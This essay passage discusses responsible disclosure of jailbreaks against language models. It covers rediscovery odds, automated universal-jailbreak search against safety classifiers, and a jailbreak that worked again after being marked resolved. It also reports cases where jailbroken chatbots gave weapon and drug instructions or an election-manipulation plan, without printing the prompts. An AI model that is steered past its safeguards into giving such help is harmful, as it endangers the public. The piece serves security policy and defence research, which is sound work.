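If a developer doesn't reply to the finder or to a coordinator, the finder has reason to announce that the jailbreak exists and that the company hasn't responded. Publishing the prompt itself becomes more dangerous, because the silence may mean that nobody is working on a fix. Before publicly accusing the company, the finder should allow for an ordinary mistake, such as a report in a spam folder.

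Rediscovery is harder to judge. When a second person reports the same technique, attackers may have found it too. If, for example, there is a 1% chance each day that somebody else will find a jailbreak and post it, the chance that it becomes public is about 26% within 30 days and 60% within 90. A finder who learns of a second report should shorten the developer's deadline and warn other affected developers at once, but should not publish the prompt, because that would make it available to every attacker.

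### Are other people finding the same flaws?

Open-source maintainers increasingly think that AI tools now help people rediscover flaws quickly. In April, Stanley (2026) asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether keeping AI-found flaws secret still had any point. Two days later, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within a few days of each other, before a fix could go in.

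The kernel developers then changed their rules. *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as already public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* names Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, as the author. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said in the same discussion that maintainers of several widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree.

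In a case from November 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw in many servers' firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer. Google found it too, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). Fixes may take months. Finding bugs is now faster than fixing them, so an embargo of any length has drawbacks.

A firm called ROI AI wrote that people were exaggerating how common duplicates are. It had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, a cloud software project that Stanley helps coordinate, and he hadn't called any of them duplicates. A dozen reports from one company is weak evidence against the kernel team's experience. The firm's stronger point was that it would not have reported one serious bug if it had known that the project would make the report public. Ending embargoes may therefore leave maintainers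 with fewer reports.

Jailbreaks differ from software bugs because many prompts may get past a model's safeguards, while a software bug is usually in one place. Two people searching separately may find different jailbreaks. An attacker can use any good jailbreak, so how hard it is to find one matters more than the chance that two people find the same one.

Automation is making jailbreaks easier to find. UK AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which finds universal jailbreaks automatically using only information about whether the system blocked each attempt. It worked against Anthropic's classifiers, which people had earlier attacked for more than 3,700 hours with one full success. UK AISI described its announcement of the method as part of its responsible disclosure process.

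Keeping a jailbreak secret still protects some models much more than others. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Grok is cheap to find, so publishing one would help a capable attacker little, whereas publishing one for Fable 5 would remove a real obstacle. Finders should therefore keep techniques private for longer when the model is well defended. They should still be careful with jailbreaks that are cheap to find, because many people who could copy a prompt couldn't run an automated search for one.

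### A "resolved" jailbreak that worked again

David Kuszmar (spelled "Kuzsmar" by CERT/CC) found the Inception jailbreak, which worked on eight chatbots in 2025. He wrote about his jailbreaks in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in July 2026. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* summarises his article.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, gives his account of what happened next. Kuszmar had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, working with staff at the institute that runs CERT/CC. The models gave him recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, and the company marked them "resolved".

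A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again, and exactly the same prompts worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his emails, and that even a simple list of banned phrases would have caught the prompts.

This is Kuszmar's own account, and it leaves several explanations open. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts on one version of Claude and then released another without the block. The fix may have covered only some of the ways people use Claude, or may never have been reliable. "Resolved" may also have meant only that staff had closed the report. The outputs sound alarming, but Kuszmar can show that the safeguard failed without proving that they would help anyone build a weapon.

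A fix that later fails is worse than a leaky one if the technique is already public. Suppose a complete fix on day 10 of the earlier example fails on day 200 and nobody notices. The total harm over the year is 3,310 if the finder published the technique on day 90, compared with 175 if the finder kept it private.

Kuszmar's experience is a good reason not to release a prompt just because the developer says it has fixed the problem. The finder or a coordinator should repeat the test first. The public notice should then give the model version, the date and the number of attempts that failed, rather than just saying the problem is fixed. Someone also has to repeat the test when the developer releases a new version.

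Old techniques often keep working. Futurism reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that a jailbreak discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading chatbots. In June 2026, 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reported 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, besides the one that led to the government's order. 0DIN buys jailbreaks, so it benefits when the market looks busy, but its practice of testing each model against everything that has worked before is the right response to jailbreaks that return.

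### The case for publishing everything

People who favour full publication point out that secrecy doesn't bind attackers, who keep using the jailbreaks they hoard while honest researchers wait for permission to discuss theirs. Tarreau made this argument about software in the discussion that Stanley began. During an embargo, he wrote, users "stay exposed to anyone having the luck to find the same problem". Another participant, Renaud Allard, replied that embargoes had always been a very poor idea.

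Openness can also produce better fixes. According to the kernel's rules, a small closed group may miss legitimate uses of the software or lack the means to test a repair properly. With jailbreaks, a closed team might block a prompt and also stop security staff from doing their work, as Fable 5's new classifier did to some extent. Publishing prompts lets outsiders check whether a claim is true, whether the fix works and what it breaks.

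Research on defences also depends on public attacks. Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on known strategies, and FAR.AI assembled most of its tests from public techniques. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found a way to automatically generate strings of text that broke through chatbots' defences. They published some of the strings and held others back to limit misuse, according to The New York Times (2023). They hoped companies would stop the specific attacks, but warned that nobody knew how to stop all attacks of this kind.

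Publishing jailbreaks was easier to justify in 2023, because a jailbroken chatbot could do much less. Publishing one that gets a strong model to help with cyberattacks could now give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Full publication is still a good choice for techniques that give attackers little new capability, and for old ones that no longer work on any model worth attacking. If a universal jailbreak still works on a leading model, sharing the prompt only with vetted researchers can preserve most of the scientific benefit.

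Some people who usually publish their findings have reached a similar view. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator decided to withhold what he claimed was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the claim he made about Fable 5 in June.

Withholding the prompt kept attackers from copying the technique, but it also left outsiders unable to tell whether the technique was real. An independent tester could settle such a claim without publishing the prompt. The tester would choose the harmful requests, watch Pliny run the technique on them and announce only the success rate.

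### What researchers, users and the public need

Researchers need the most detail. They need the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the number of failed attempts to check a fix, but often need only the idea behind the technique and a varied set of examples to design a defence.

Users need to know whether the product they rely on is affected and what they can do about it. An October 2026 investigation by the news site Transformer gave them roughly this information. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a conversation of nearly 50,000 words, over several days, led Claude Opus 4.6 to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The plan included 135 fake TikTok personas and 3,000 accounts to flood comment sections.

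Transformer named the model, outlined the method and withheld the prompts. It also reported that Opus 4.6 was an older model still available to paying customers, so a company that had built a product on it could consider moving to a newer version. The article doesn't establish how much the plan would add to what a competent political consultant could write, so readers learned less about how serious the failure was.

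The wider public mostly needs aggregate figures, such as how many reports of serious jailbreaks each developer received, how long the fixes took and how many of the jailbreaks later worked again. These figures give attackers little help, and they would let voters and lawmakers judge whether safeguards are improving, which is hard to do when the only news is an occasional dramatic case.

These needs suggest releasing the details in stages:

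| Detail | When to publish it | Reason to wait longer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, affected models, rough severity | On a date set at the start, at most about 60 days after the report | Another affected developer is days away from a fix |
| General idea of the technique | After repeated tests show that the fixes work on all affected hosted models | The idea alone is enough to rebuild the prompt |
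| Exact prompts | When they no longer give attackers a capability gain | Variants still work on current models |
| Dangerous output | Never | |

The kernel developers already divide information about software flaws in much this way. They ask anyone who reports an AI-found bug on a public list to mention that a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) exists, but to give it only to maintainers who request it. The kernel's security team also keeps exploits and private discussions confidential permanently unless the reporter agrees to release them.

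Researchers shouldn't have to wait for the later stages. FAR.AI's offer to share its unredacted report with established researchers is a reasonable start, but it favours people affiliated with an institution, and many skilled jailbreakers aren't. A coordinator could accept other evidence, such as a record of reporting jailbreaks responsibly. The developer shouldn't decide alone who gets access, because it could turn away its critics.

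Some research doesn't require access to the prompts. A researcher with a new classifier could send it to the coordinator, which would run it on the private prompts and report how often it failed and on what type of attack. This would be slower than working with the prompts directly, and the coordinator would need money and staff, but it would let people without formal credentials test their ideas on current attacks.
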